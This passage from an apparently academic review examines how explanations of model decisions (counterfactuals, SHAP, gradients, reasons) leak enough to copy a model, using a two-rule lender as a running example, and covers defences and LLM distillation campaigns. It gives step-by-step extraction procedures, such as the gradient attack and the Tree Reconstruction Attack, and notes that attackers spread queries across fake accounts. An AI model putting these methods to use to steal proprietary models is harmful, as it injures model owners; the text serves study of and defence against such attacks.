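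In a follow-up, Ezzeddine, Akel and colleagues (2025), in *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance*, put noise in the model, in the explainer, or in both. One of their two datasets describes 20,640 housing records, and the model predicts whether the median house value is above or below the midpoint. The attacker sent between 50 and 1,000 queries. With noise only in the explainer, agreement on the housing data was as follows:

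| Noise in the explainer | Lowest agreement (%) | Highest agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 60 | 78 |
| 0.5 | 62 | 75 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 72 |

(These are noise settings, where a higher number means more privacy. They are not values of ε, where a higher number means less.)

Half of the housing records are above the midpoint, so a surrogate that guesses at random would agree with the model about 50 per cent of the time. At the strongest noise setting, the attacker's worst result was no better than that, and the best was 72 per cent, barely above the 70 per cent the attacker got from 50 queries without noise. The defence therefore worked as it should, because it forced the attacker to send up to twenty times as many queries for about the same copy.

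Adding noise to the model as well lowered agreement further. With the model's noise at 0.1, the attacker's best agreement was 76 per cent without noise in the explainer and 70 per cent with it. But noise in the model also makes its decisions worse, which would affect all of a lender's loans. On the other dataset, which uses brain recordings to predict whether someone's eyes are open, the strongest setting reduced accuracy from 94 to 85 per cent and the share of positive cases the model found from 90 to 66 per cent.

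Noise in the explainer doesn't change any decisions, but it makes the explanations worse. Ezzeddine and colleagues measured this with prediction gain, which is how much the counterfactual raises the model's score for the desired outcome. On the housing data, the gain fell from 0.488 without noise to 0.055 at the strongest setting. Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a score of 0.30 and approves anyone at 0.50. A gain of 0.488 would raise the applicant's score to about 0.79, but a gain of 0.055 would raise it only to about 0.36, so an applicant who made every suggested change would still be refused. On the brain recordings, the gain fell from 0.568 to 0.222, which would raise this applicant's score to about 0.52, just enough for approval.

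Noise strong enough to hide the boundary from the attacker also seems to hide it from the applicant, because both want a counterfactual to show them a case on the other side. Their needs differ when the explanation is a narrow reason.

The formal guarantee covers the records that the generator learned from, so it doesn't establish how well the noise protects the model. The evidence that noise slows copying comes from experiments with one type of attack, and a different attack might get around the noise.

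### Randomising which features look important

Nguyen and colleagues use differential privacy to hide which features most influence a model's predictions. They want to prevent a backdoor attack on a malware detector that a security company runs in the cloud. The detector learns partly from files that users submit, and it returns a SHAP explanation with each result. An attacker submits files, adds up the SHAP scores, and finds the features that most strongly suggest a file is harmless. The attacker then puts a combination of those features into harmless files and submits them as training data. After retraining, the detector treats the combination as a sign of safety, so the attacker adds it to malicious files to get them through.

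The defence, XRand, first ranks the features by their total SHAP scores on the owner's data. Each of the top k features then either keeps its place or swaps with one of the τ features just below the top k. It keeps its place with probability

p = e^β / (e^β + τ − 1)

where β depends on ε. If it swaps, XRand favours replacements that do less damage to the explanation. When a user asks for an explanation, the owner adjusts the ordinary SHAP scores to match the new order, while keeping the simple model behind the explanation as close as possible to the real one.

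For example, suppose τ is 10 and all ten possible swaps do the same damage. If e^β is 9, a top feature keeps its place half the time, and each of the ten replacements takes it 5 per cent of the time. The largest ratio is 50 to 5, so ε for this feature is ln 10, about 2.3. But the owner has to add up ε for every feature the method protects. For ten features the total is about 23, which allows a ratio of ten billion, so the guarantee means very little for the ranking as a whole. Swapping more often tightens the guarantee, but as ε approaches zero, each top feature loses its place ten times out of eleven, and the explanation no longer shows which features the model relies on.

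Nguyen and colleagues tested XRand against the backdoor attack, and Oksuz and colleagues list its effect on copying as unvalidated. XRand would probably make an attacker waste some queries in an attack like AUTOLYCUS, which varies the high-scoring features first. But XRand doesn't change the model's decisions, so an attacker who varied a falsely promoted feature several times without changing the decision could move on to the next one.

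### Why small amounts of noise fail

The easiest defence is to disturb each explanation slightly. Oksuz and colleagues report a test of this against an attack on image classifiers, in which the surrogate learned from both the predictions and the explanations. The disturbance came from a standard technique for finding small changes that mislead a model. It changed the attack's accuracy by only 0.49 percentage points on photographs of house numbers and 0.65 on small photographs of animals and vehicles. They suggest that an explanation can look different and still contain enough structure to copy from. The surrogate may also have learned mostly from the predictions, which the defence did not change.

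Another weakness of purely random noise is that an attacker can average it away. Suppose the lender states its 5K threshold with a random error of typically about 2K. The average of 100 independent answers will typically be off by about 200. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) leaves random noise out of its analysis of altered predictions for this reason.

Tang and colleagues show that even if the lender gives the same altered answer every time, an attacker who knows the method can partly undo the alteration too. The attacker applies the alteration to many possible original scores and averages the ones that produce the answer they received. That average is the best estimate of the original score. To resist this, the lender has to make many different scores lead to the same answer.

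Tang and colleagues prove how much this can achieve. For a single score Y and a released answer Ŷ, their result says that no estimate of Y can have a mean squared error below

e^(2h) / (2πe)

where h measures the uncertainty about Y that remains after seeing Ŷ. Suppose the lender replaces exact approval scores with bands 0.2 wide, and every score within a band is equally likely. Then h is ln 0.2, and the formula implies a typical error of at least 0.048, however clever the attacker is. The attacker's best guess, the middle of the band, is typically off by 0.058.

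This is a guarantee about the model, but it covers only the scores. To limit the loss to ordinary users, ModelGuard never changes the top answer, so an attacker still learns every decision. ModelGuard would not protect a lender that tells applicants only whether it has approved them.

Wang and colleagues conclude that an effective alteration has to suit both the query and the method the attacker will use to train the surrogate. They measure a defence's distortion as the average gap between the true answers and the released ones, and they compare defences only at equal distortion. Otherwise pure noise would rank best, because it protects the model completely, even though it makes the answers useless to everyone. Their advice is hard for an owner to follow, because an attacker has no reason to reveal their training method.

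### Limits at the service boundary

An owner can keep each explanation accurate but give fewer of them. Oksuz and colleagues suggest that owners may need to limit the number, variety or precision of the counterfactuals they give, since several different counterfactuals show a copier more of the boundary. But applicants also benefit from variety. Someone with an income of 30K, four missed payments and a one-year-old account fails the lender's second rule. The lender could tell them that it would have approved them with two missed payments, or with an account at least two years old. The applicant can't undo a missed payment but can wait a year, so if the lender gives only the first counterfactual, they learn nothing they can use.

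The owner can also withhold explanations where the law allows it. This protects the model less than it seems to, because an attacker can produce explanations from the model's predictions, for example by training a surrogate model and explaining that. Oksuz and colleagues cite an attack that kept part of its advantage this way.

Query limits and monitoring apply to the people who request explanations and leave the explanations unchanged. In the earlier example, the attacker would be easy to spot if one account submitted the same 30-year-old with incomes of 4K, 68K, 36K and so on. If eight accounts sent one application each, every application would look normal. Tang and colleagues raise this objection to any system that tracks how much each user has learned, because attackers can share the work. They also point out that detecting odd queries relies on the strong assumption that an attacker's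 queries differ from everyone else's. An attacker can use realistic cases, and some attacks based on counterfactuals need so few queries that they resemble ordinary use.

Attackers do spread their queries across accounts in practice. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three rival laboratories generated more than 16 million exchanges with its language model, Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, which a busy customer could easily reach. A lender that checks identity documents can block fake accounts more easily than an online service can, but it can't easily rule out real people paid to apply.

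Watermarks help only after a model has been stolen. The owner trains the model to give a particular answer to a secret input, and later tests whether a suspected copy gives the same answer. As Tang and colleagues note, this can't stop someone from using a copy privately or studying it to plan another attack. Watermarks are also poorly suited to readable models. In a model with two rules, the planted answer would need a third rule that anyone who read the model could see, and the lender would give a deliberately odd decision to any real applicant who matched that rule.

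### Hidden and altered reasoning in language models

Developers of language models face a similar problem. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a rival can train another model on that text, which is called distillation. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) notes that proprietary models often omit the reasoning or show only a summary. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026) explains that the reasoning can reveal information missing from the final answer and help others reproduce the model's abilities. Summaries only partly reduce what a copier gains. According to Anthropic's figures, reported by 许 in the Chinese news article *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a copy trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, compared with 71.8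 per cent when trained on summaries. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the company's newer defences, which also aim to stop people from extracting the hidden text, had cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent.

Other methods show the reasoning but change it to make it less useful for training a copy. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to a set of probabilities. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) shifts these probabilities towards tokens that seem plausible but are worse for training, and it estimates the harm using a stand-in for the copier's model. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) found that this method often produced ungrammatical text, nonsense and endless repetition, and *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports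 reasoning that switched to another language after a question in English. Another approach is to rewrite the reasoning once it is finished. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), this cut a copy's accuracy on the exam-style test MMLU-Pro to about 10 per cent, close to random guessing. But *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a defence can look effective straight after distillation and fail once the copier trains the copy further.

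Even unaltered, a reasoning trace is not a faithful reason in the sense used for rule sets, because nothing guarantees that it describes what produced the answer. A developer who hides it may therefore not be hiding the true explanation. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, concedes that the reasoning is not always reliable, but objects to hiding it because it is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. Hiding it protects the developer's model but leaves customers less able to stop a mistake in time.

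### Whether a noisy reason is a false one

The main objection to adding noise is that it may give a refused applicant a wrong reason. If noise turns the 5K threshold into 4.5K, an applicant may raise their income to 4.6K, reapply, and be refused again. With XRand, an applicant whom the model refused mostly because of income might read that the age of their account mattered most. Neither applicant can tell from the explanation that it is wrong. A narrow reason may include conditions that the model ignores, but the model would refuse everyone who fits that reason.

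Random noise may also hurt the applicant more than the attacker. The attacker collects hundreds of explanations and can average out the errors, while the applicant gets only one and has to act on it, even if it is wrong.

Defenders of altered explanations can reply that an approximate explanation is often good enough. LIME and SHAP explanations are already approximations, and many people find them useful. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tested noise, clipping (capping extreme scores) and masking (hiding some scores) on 15 ways of explaining image classifiers. These changes reduced leaks about who was in the training data by 46.5 to 95 per cent, while the explanations lost at most 3.3 per cent of their usefulness on average. The paper didn't test whether the same changes would stop copying. Its result also applies better to some explanations than to others. A heat map of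 an image still points to the right object if some of its pixels are slightly off, but a small error in an income threshold can determine whether somebody gets a loan.

An owner can also alter an explanation without making it false. The lender could tell the applicant on 4K that it would have approved them at 8K, which is true and doesn't reveal the 5K threshold. The lender can check this by running the model on the altered case before sending the explanation. The same check would have caught noisy counterfactuals that fail to change the decision. Because the check uses the original model, any formal guarantee for the training data would hold only if the lender had trained that model privately too. The protection is modest, because an attacker who knows about 4K and 8K needs only two more queries, at 6K and 5K, to find that the threshold is above 4K and no higher than 5K. The applicant, who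 won't make those queries, may put off applying until they earn 8K when 5K would have been enough.

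## The case for telling the affected person more

The applicant who waits until they earn 8K was given a true explanation that served them badly. Researchers who judge explanations by how useful they are to the recipient would object that a narrow reason includes conditions that made no difference to the decision, and that an applicant who acts on those conditions may waste time or money.

### Reasons with no spare conditions

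A reason is irredundant if dropping any one of its conditions would lose the guarantee of the decision. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, call this a sufficient reason, and logicians also know it as a prime implicant. For a refused applicant, a set of true conditions e is irredundant if:

1. The model refuses everyone who meets all the conditions in e.
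2. For each condition in e, the model would approve at least one possible person who meets all the others.

Removing one condition at a time is enough to check whether any are unnecessary. If some smaller set of the conditions guaranteed a refusal, any larger set containing it would too, so at least one of the single removals would leave a set that still guarantees a refusal.

The lender gave the 19-year-old the reason "income under 5K, aged 20 or under, and renting". Without the age and renting conditions, this reason would still guarantee a refusal, because the lender refuses everyone on that income. Without the income condition, it would no longer guarantee a refusal, because the lender approves plenty of young tenants. The reason is therefore faithful but not irredundant, and the only irredundant reason for this applicant is "income under 5K".

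Zhong and colleagues defend the mention of age by pointing out that the lender could split the income rule by age without changing any decision. But whether a reason is irredundant depends only on the model's decisions. The split model gives each applicant the same decision as the original, so both models have the same irredundant reasons, and none of those mentions age.

Age is globally redundant even in the split model, which was supposed to justify mentioning it. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) defines a condition in a rule as globally redundant if, when the condition is reversed, other rules already give the same decision to everyone who fits the changed rule. Reversing "aged 20 or under" in the rule for younger applicants gives "income under 5K and over 20", which the other half of the split already covers with the same decision.

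A defender could reply that a lender who really ran the split model would check every low-income applicant's age, which would make age part of how the model works. It would, but the check would not affect the decision, because the lender would also refuse a 40-year-old on 4K. Someone who asks why the lender refused them presumably wants to know what affected the decision.

### Redundancy in readable models

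FaithfulDefense adds redundant conditions on purpose, but many readable models contain them anyway. People usually explain a decision tree's answer by reading out the path that the case followed. Audemard and colleagues describe a small tree that recognises a type of orchid. For one plant, the path tests scent, number of leaves, size of flowers and pattern of growth, but scent and growth are enough to settle the answer.

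Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that there is no limit to how much longer a decision-tree path can be than the irredundant reason inside it. They worry, for example, that a physician who reads such a path will miss the symptoms that matter. When they trained trees on 67 public datasets with two programs, an average of 32.1 per cent of paths contained something redundant with one program and 46.9 per cent with the other. The figure was 38 per cent for a tree trained on German credit data and 73 per cent for one trained on lending data, although neither tree was more than six tests deep. On average, the redundant paths in the lending tree could lose a quarter of their features.

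Even trees that researchers had optimised to be as small as possible had this redundancy, but removing it is quick. With the first program, removal took 0.06 seconds per tree on average, while training took 70 seconds.

Rule sets have far fewer redundant conditions than classification trees. Siala and colleagues found globally redundant conditions in 175 of the 196 classification trees they learned with a standard toolkit, and about a third of the conditions in those trees were redundant. With two programs that learn rule sets, only 13 of 127 models and 20 of 180 had redundant conditions, and almost none of the conditions in those models were redundant. So an owner with a rule set can usually give an irredundant reason by stating the rule, but not when using FaithfulDefense.

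An owner who converts a points system into rules starts with more redundant conditions. The rule given to the applicant earning 30K included "income is 20K or more", although the lender would have refused them at any income. That redundant condition was there before the owner had added any. The owner could remove it in a fraction of a second and then explain the decision using only the payment record and the new account.

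### Choosing between irredundant reasons

Some applicants have more than one irredundant reason for being refused. If an applicant meets both of the lender's rules for refusal, each rule is such a reason.

In large models, the number of irredundant reasons can be very large. Audemard and colleagues trained trees with no limit on depth and counted the irredundant reasons for individual cases. The median case had about 459 trillion in a lending dataset and 16 in the COMPAS data on reoffending. The lending tree had about 2,600 nodes, far more than anyone could read, but its owner could obey a rule against redundancy and still have an enormous choice of reasons. Audemard and colleagues suggest also reporting the conditions that appear in every irredundant reason. The median lending case had 8 of those, out of 226 that appeared in at least one.

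That freedom allows a compromise in which the owner could give only irredundant reasons, but pick the one with the lowest support. This might protect a large tree fairly well. It would not protect the two-rule lender when the 19-year-old applies, because the only irredundant reason fits 120 people. It would give the least protection to the short, readable models that Zhong and colleagues want companies to use.

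Other methods, such as Anchors and the summary-explanations of Rudin and Shaposhnik, instead favour reasons that fit many people. Anchors selects the rule with the widest coverage among those that are precise enough. A broad reason is more useful to an applicant who wants to contest a decision. If the lender says that it refuses everyone with an income under 5K, and the applicant knows a 40-year-old on 4K who got a loan, the applicant can cite that loan as a counterexample. The narrow reason makes no claim about 40-year-olds, so the same loan would not contradict it.

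A broader rule can be less accurate when it comes from probing a model from outside. Siala and colleagues generated anchors for four models trained on loans from the website Lending Club, and examined pairs of anchors that predicted opposite outcomes. Depending on the model, both anchors could apply to the same borrower in between 1 and 9 per cent of these pairs. These conflicts arise because Anchors allows its rules to have exceptions, not because the rules are broad.

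### Why a reason may not show what to change

An irredundant reason explains a decision but doesn't always show how to reverse it. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (Ji and Darwiche, 2026) gives the example of Susan, a patient whom a model classes as susceptible to a disease. She is over 55 and overweight, and she has blood type A. Her age and weight are enough for the prediction, and so are her age and blood type. If her doctor mentions only her age and weight, Susan may conclude that losing weight would change the result. It wouldn't, because her age and blood type would still be enough.

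Ji and Darwiche therefore distinguish sufficient reasons, which guarantee the decision, from necessary reasons, which show what would have to change to reverse it. Susan would have to be younger, or change both her weight and her blood type. She can't change her age or blood type, so she has no recourse, meaning nothing she could do would reverse the decision.

The applicant who could be refused under either of the lender's rules could make Susan's mistake. If the lender mentions only income, they may raise their income to 6K, reapply, and be refused for missed payments. Zhong and colleagues propose a notice that there may be other reasons, which would at least warn the applicant.

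### The applicant who waits until 21

The notice is less help to the 19-year-old. They read that the lender refused them because their income is under 5K, they are aged 20 or under, and they rent. They can't easily earn more, so they wait until they are 21 and reapply, still on 4K. The lender refuses them under the same rule. The old reason no longer fits, so FaithfulDefense works out a new one, which might mention savings instead of age. If the applicant then spends a year saving, the lender will refuse them again.

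Neither reason was false. Each described a group of people whom the lender refuses, without guaranteeing approval to anyone who left the group. But an applicant could easily read it as a guarantee, and a warning about other reasons suggests that something is missing from the list, not that most of the list is irrelevant. Someone who changed one of the three conditions at random would pick the one that matters a third of the time, or one time in eight if there were seven added conditions. Most people would do better, because they would guess that a lender cares about income, but they would be relying on their own knowledge of lending, not on the explanation.

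*Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (Vo, Chau and colleagues, 2025) analyses how partial explanations lead people to harm themselves. Its main example is car insurance. Let g(x) be the premium the insurer's model sets for a driver with details x, and let x₀ be the driver's present details. Changing from x₀ to x costs the driver c, so the change is worth making if the saving, g(x₀) − g(x), is at least c. But the driver doesn't know g and relies on an approximation f, such as a simple model the insurer supplies as its explanation.

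Vo and colleagues prove that such an explanation can be safe for people with every possible cost only if

f(x₀) − f(x) ≤ g(x₀) − g(x)

for every change x that would really lower the premium. In other words, the explanation must never overstate the gain. Suppose a driver believes that installing a device to record their driving would save 300, when it would really save 100. If the device costs 200, they buy it expecting to be 100 better off and end up 100 worse off. Whenever an explanation overstates a gain, some cost lies between the real gain and the apparent one, and a person who faces that cost will make a change they regret. Vo and colleagues note that nothing in the design of LIME or SHAP prevents this.

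They didn't study narrow reasons, and their inequality covers only changes that bring some real improvement. Turning 21 brings the applicant none, so a reason that makes it look worth waiting for does harm if waiting has any downside, such as losing two years the applicant could have spent looking for better-paid work.

Vo and colleagues' remedy is to recommend a specific change and state what the model would then decide. The lender could tell the 19-year-old that it would approve them with an income of 5K. The applicant compares that offer with staying as they are and takes whichever is better, so the recommendation can't leave them worse off. A counterfactual explanation is one kind of recommendation, but the recommended change doesn't have to be the smallest possible. The 2026 version of *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* adds that recommendations can bring about every response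 that leaves the person no worse off, so a company that wants to avoid harm needs no other kind of explanation to influence what people do.

This guarantee assumes that people either follow the recommendation exactly or do nothing, and that the model stays the same in the meantime, but either assumption may not hold. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that lenders routinely retrain their models. They also imagine a model that favours applicants with two to four years in their job but not those with five or more, so an applicant who stays too long loses the benefit. They cite a proposal to treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that the lender would have to approve anyone who had made the suggested change, even if its model had changed since.

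### The power to choose what people hear

Leaving conditions out can mislead an applicant just as adding them can. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, a lender advises someone to earn more and reduce their debts, but doesn't mention that its model also counts how long they have been in their current job. The applicant moves to a better-paid job, loses their long tenure, and may still not get the loan.

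Barocas and colleagues conclude that partial explanations give the decision-maker a new kind of power. A lender that explains how to qualify for a loan has to decide which interest rate the explanation will cover, and it could pick the one that earns it the most. FaithfulDefense is designed to use this power for the model owner's benefit, and an owner could use the same freedom to hide an improper reason.

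They suggest that companies should at least disclose how they generate explanations. This would help in a narrow way, because an applicant who knew that the lender adds true but irrelevant conditions would be less likely to wait for a birthday. They also suggest exploring a fiduciary duty, like a lawyer's duty to act in a client's best interests. A lender under that duty could hardly choose a reason because it was uninformative. Finally, they want research on what people do after receiving an explanation. That evidence matters here because Zhong and colleagues tested their method on datasets and simulated attackers, not on applicants, and Vo and colleagues assume in their theorems that people weigh drawbacks and gains correctly.

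But telling people more also reveals more about the model. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that several different counterfactuals are often more informative than the nearest one alone. Other researchers propose interactive tools that let applicants try out changes. Barocas and colleagues think these may be the most promising ways to help applicants, but concede that each could reveal enough for someone to reconstruct the model, and that companies worried about copying are unlikely to offer them. On this they agree with Zhong and colleagues.

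Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Margin-distancing for safe model explanation*, propose letting an organisation publish examples of past decisions but leave out cases close to the boundary, so that people get some idea of how the model works without learning exactly how to get past it. For a simple class of linear models, they prove that leaving out more of these cases never makes it easier for people to predict which small changes would succeed. But the people near the boundary are the ones a small change would help. If a lender publishes a refusal at 2K and an approval at 30K, someone on 4K doesn't learn that another 1K would be enough.

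Yan and Zhang also mention OpenSCHUFA, a project in which citizens pooled their data to try to reverse-engineer a scoring system. In a case like that, the people trying to uncover the model are the people it scores, so a defence that slows down a commercial rival also slows them down.

### The reply from FaithfulDefense's authors

Zhong and colleagues give three reasons for not trying to provide recourse.

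Loan models rely largely on credit history and employment, which applicants generally can't change at will. Even where change is possible, a bank can't tell how hard it would be for a particular applicant to, say, find a better-paid job, so its advice may be useless or too prescriptive. Barocas and colleagues would accept much of this. They add that a lender could find out only by prying into an applicant's health, family and plans, which would be a serious invasion of privacy.

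This is a good argument against requiring lenders to find the best course of action for everyone, but a weaker defence of narrow reasons. In the analysis by Vo and colleagues, the company doesn't know anyone's costs either, and a recommendation is still safe because the applicant can decline it. A lender also doesn't need to know what waiting costs a 19-year-old in order to avoid suggesting that it might help.

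FaithfulDefense tries to hide which features matter to a model by mixing them with others that don't. Zhong and colleagues' second argument is that no defence could keep a model's features secret while providing recourse, because telling an applicant that changing a feature would change the decision reveals that the model uses that feature. They fear that banks would then return to black boxes, and they see no point in giving false recourse.

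Telling the affected person more does conflict with protecting the model. An irredundant reason also creates this conflict, because every condition in it matters. The conflict is more serious the more a copier gains from learning which features a model uses. Most people could guess that a lender looks at income and missed payments. The thresholds and combinations are harder to guess, and a recommendation of 5K also reveals one of those thresholds.

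Third, Zhong and colleagues read the law as requiring an explanation but not recourse, and suggest that lawmakers may have stopped there because recourse is often impossible or impractical. Even if they are right about the law, a lender could meet its legal duty and still misdirect applicants.

Zhong and colleagues still expect a narrow reason to help people check their data, appeal and improve their situation. People can check their data well for the conditions in the rule. The claim about improvement is harder to accept, because the method is designed to hide which improvements would count. An appeal could go wrong in the same way, because the applicant might argue about an age limit the lender doesn't have.

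The lender could prevent some of this with a stronger notice saying that changing some of the listed conditions may not change the decision. This would give away almost nothing, since an attacker who has read the FaithfulDefense paper already knows it. The 19-year-old would have less reason to wait until 21, but still wouldn't know that they need to earn 5K, which the lender is trying to keep secret.

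## How much explanations add to what predictions already reveal

Keeping the 5K threshold secret protects the lender only if an attacker couldn't work it out from the decisions alone. In the earlier example, an attacker who saw only decisions found the threshold for one profile in eight queries, while the reason "income under 5K" would have revealed it in one.

Oksuz and colleagues call this kind of difference marginal leakage, and define it in their 2026 review as

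Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

where A is the attack, o the predictions, e the explanations, K what the attacker already knows, Q the query budget, and M a measure of success such as agreement. Both terms describe the same attack with the same knowledge and the same number of queries. Only the explanations differ.

Suppose the lender's second rule refuses 20 of its 1,000 past applicants, in addition to the 120 refused under the income rule. After one query without a reason, the attacker can do little better than approve everyone, which agrees with the lender on 86 per cent of applicants. With the reason, agreement is 98 per cent, so the marginal leakage is 12 points. After eight queries, the attacker without reasons has found the 5K threshold and may guess that it applies to everybody, which also gives 98 per cent. The attacker with reasons has had seven queries left to look for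 the second rule, but finding it would add only 2 points. Because marginal leakage depends so much on the number of queries, Oksuz and colleagues recommend plotting agreement against that number and comparing how many queries each attack needs to reach the same agreement.

Most attack papers don't separate what explanations leak from what predictions already reveal. They usually compare a complete new attack, with its own way of choosing queries and training the surrogate, with an older attack that used only predictions. If the new attack does better, the improvement may come from the explanations or from better queries. Counting queries is also a problem because a service may run its model many times to produce one LIME or SHAP explanation, so a single query with an explanation can contain information from many evaluations.

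### Gradients

The largest measured gains come from gradients. One gradient gives away a linear model, and Milli and colleagues worked out in 2018 how far this extends to a neural network with one layer of hidden units. The network's score is

f(x) = Σ wᵢ max(Aᵢ · x, 0)

summed over h hidden units, where x has d features. Each unit switches on at a flat boundary in the space of inputs. Between boundaries the score is linear and the gradient doesn't change, so the attack looks for the places where it does:

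1. Draw a random line through the input space.
2. Search along it by repeated halving for two nearby points with different gradients. One unit has switched on or off between them.
3. Subtract one gradient from the other. The result is that unit's weights, possibly with the wrong sign.
4. Continue along the line until all h units have turned up, then use the scores of a few more points to settle the signs.

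If the hidden units' weight vectors are linearly independent, this attack recovers a network with h hidden units with high probability. The number of queries it needs is proportional to h log h and doesn't depend on the number of input features, d. An attacker who sees only scores needs a number at least proportional to d × h. Ignoring constants, a network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units takes hundreds of queries to recover with explanations and about 78,000 with scores alone.

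Much of the saving comes from a gradient containing d numbers, one for each feature, while a score is only one number. An attacker with exact scores can estimate a gradient by changing each feature slightly in turn, and Milli and colleagues show that their attack then works with about d times as many queries. A gradient therefore replaces roughly d score queries, which is 784 for a small image but perhaps 20 for a loan application. An attacker who gets only yes or no can't estimate gradients this way, because such a small change almost never alters the decision.

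Their experiments come close to isolating marginal leakage because they compare the same kind of surrogate trained with and without gradients. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the copy of a small image-recognition network reached 95 per cent accuracy after 10 queries with gradients and 1,000 without. For the same type of network trained on colour photographs, the copy needed 100 queries with gradients and 10,000 without. For two larger networks, gradients cut the number of queries only tenfold. Smoothing the gradients by averaging them over noisy copies of the image, as some explanation tools do, made practically no difference to the attacker.

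Gradients helped even more when the attacker had no realistic images and sent random noise. On the digits, a copy made from 10 queries with gradients was 84 per cent accurate, while one made from 10,000 queries without them was 71 per cent accurate. A later attack, MEGEX, also works without real images. According to Oksuz and colleagues, it needed 2.5 million queries to match the accuracy on colour photographs that a prediction-only attack reached with 20 million. Even 2.5 million queries is far more than a lender would answer.

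### Counterfactuals

In 2020, Aïvodji and colleagues tested the simplest way to use counterfactuals, in which the attacker adds each one to the surrogate's training data as another case with a known answer. One of their targets was a neural network that uses US census records (the Adult dataset) to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. After 1,000 queries, agreement was about 94 per cent for an attacker who had records from the same source, about 93 per cent for one who knew only how common each value of each feature was, and 84 to 86 per cent for one who knew nothing about the data and sampled at random.

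For comparison, a surrogate trained on predictions alone, using 8,059 real records, reached only 81 per cent. Adding counterfactuals therefore seems to help more than making over eight times as many queries.

But this baseline looks weak. About 76 per cent of the people in the Adult data earn $50,000 or less, and the baseline surrogate was 76 per cent accurate, so it may have given nearly everyone that answer. The same may have happened on a dataset of credit-card customers, where about 78 per cent didn't default and the baseline was 78 per cent accurate. On the COMPAS data, the baseline's agreement rose from 71 to 85 per cent when the attacker tried several other network designs. Part of the gap probably reflects poor training. Aïvodji and colleagues point out that counterfactuals balance the training data automatically, because each one has the opposite answer to its query. This helps the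 attacker, but an attacker without counterfactuals can also rebalance the data by giving more weight to the rarer answer.

Treating counterfactuals as ordinary cases also wastes some of what they reveal. Suppose an attacker applies with an income of 1K and learns that the lender would approve them at 5K. A surrogate that puts its boundary midway between the refusal and the approval will place the threshold at 3K. Wang, Qian and Miao (2022) call this error "boundary shift" in *DualCF*. They submit the counterfactual as the next query and ask for its own counterfactual, which would be a refused case just under 5K. The surrogate then learns from two cases close to the boundary, one on each side, and needs fewer queries.

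DualCF works only if the service explains approvals as well as refusals, so it wouldn't work against the lender, which explains only refusals. But if the lender always gives the nearest counterfactual, the attacker doesn't need an explanation of the approval, because the explanation of the refusal already shows that the lender refuses someone on 4,999.

*Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (Dissanayake and Dutta, 2024) shows that explanations of refusals are enough to copy a model in practice too. Dissanayake and Dutta trained the surrogate to treat counterfactuals as cases near the boundary instead of ordinary approvals. On four real datasets where the service explained only refusals, their surrogate agreed with the original model more closely than one trained with the method of Aïvodji and colleagues.

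They also derive how fast the copy improves. Each nearest counterfactual gives the attacker a flat surface that touches the boundary at one point. If the approved region is convex, meaning that it has no dents, n such surfaces enclose it in a many-sided shape, or polytope. For a smooth boundary, randomly chosen queries and test cases spread evenly over all possible inputs, the expected disagreement shrinks in proportion to

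n^(−2/(d − 1))

where d is the number of features. With 3 features, halving the disagreement takes twice as many queries. With 11 it takes 32 times as many, and with 21 about 1,000 times. Counterfactuals are thus much less useful for copying a smooth, curved boundary when the model has many features. If the boundary is flat, as Otto and colleagues proved, one exact counterfactual can be enough.

### The Tree Reconstruction Attack

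Rule sets and decision trees have boundaries made of straight cuts, each at a threshold on one feature. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, use this to copy such models exactly. Their Tree Reconstruction Attack works with regions of the input space, such as "income from 5K to 20K and an account less than two years old":

1. Start a list of unexplored regions with one entry, the whole input space.
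2. Take a region from the list and query the case at its centre.
3. Ask for the nearest case inside the region that gets a different decision.
4. If there is one, note which features differ from the centre, and split the region at the counterfactual's value for each of them. Put the pieces on the list.
5. If there is none, the whole region gets the same decision. Record it and move on.
6. Stop when the list is empty.

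The paper's example has two features, each running from 0 to 1. The first query is the centre, (0.5, 0.5), and the nearest counterfactual is (0.5, 0.4). Only the second feature has changed, so the attack splits the square at 0.4 on that feature. In the upper part, the next counterfactual reveals a cut at 0.7 on the first feature. The attacker can stop at any time and still have a usable tree, because each split assigns a provisional decision to both sides.

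When the list is empty, the copy agrees with the original on every possible input. An attacker who saw only decisions and didn't know the model's form could never be sure of this, because a region that looks uniform after a thousand queries might contain a small exception. Here the service rules out exceptions by reporting that no counterfactual exists.

Let sᵢ be the number of thresholds on feature i, and m the number of features. The attack needs at most

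Σᵢ sᵢ (s₁ + 1)…(sᵢ₋₁ + 1) + (s₁ + 1)…(s_m + 1)

queries. The sum counts the queries that find a threshold, and the product counts the regions that turn out to have none. The two-rule lender has one threshold each on income, missed payments and account age, so the attack would copy it exactly in at most 7 + 8 = 15 queries. Even an attacker who knew the answer in advance could need seven to confirm it. Features that the model ignores add nothing to the total, because they have no thresholds.

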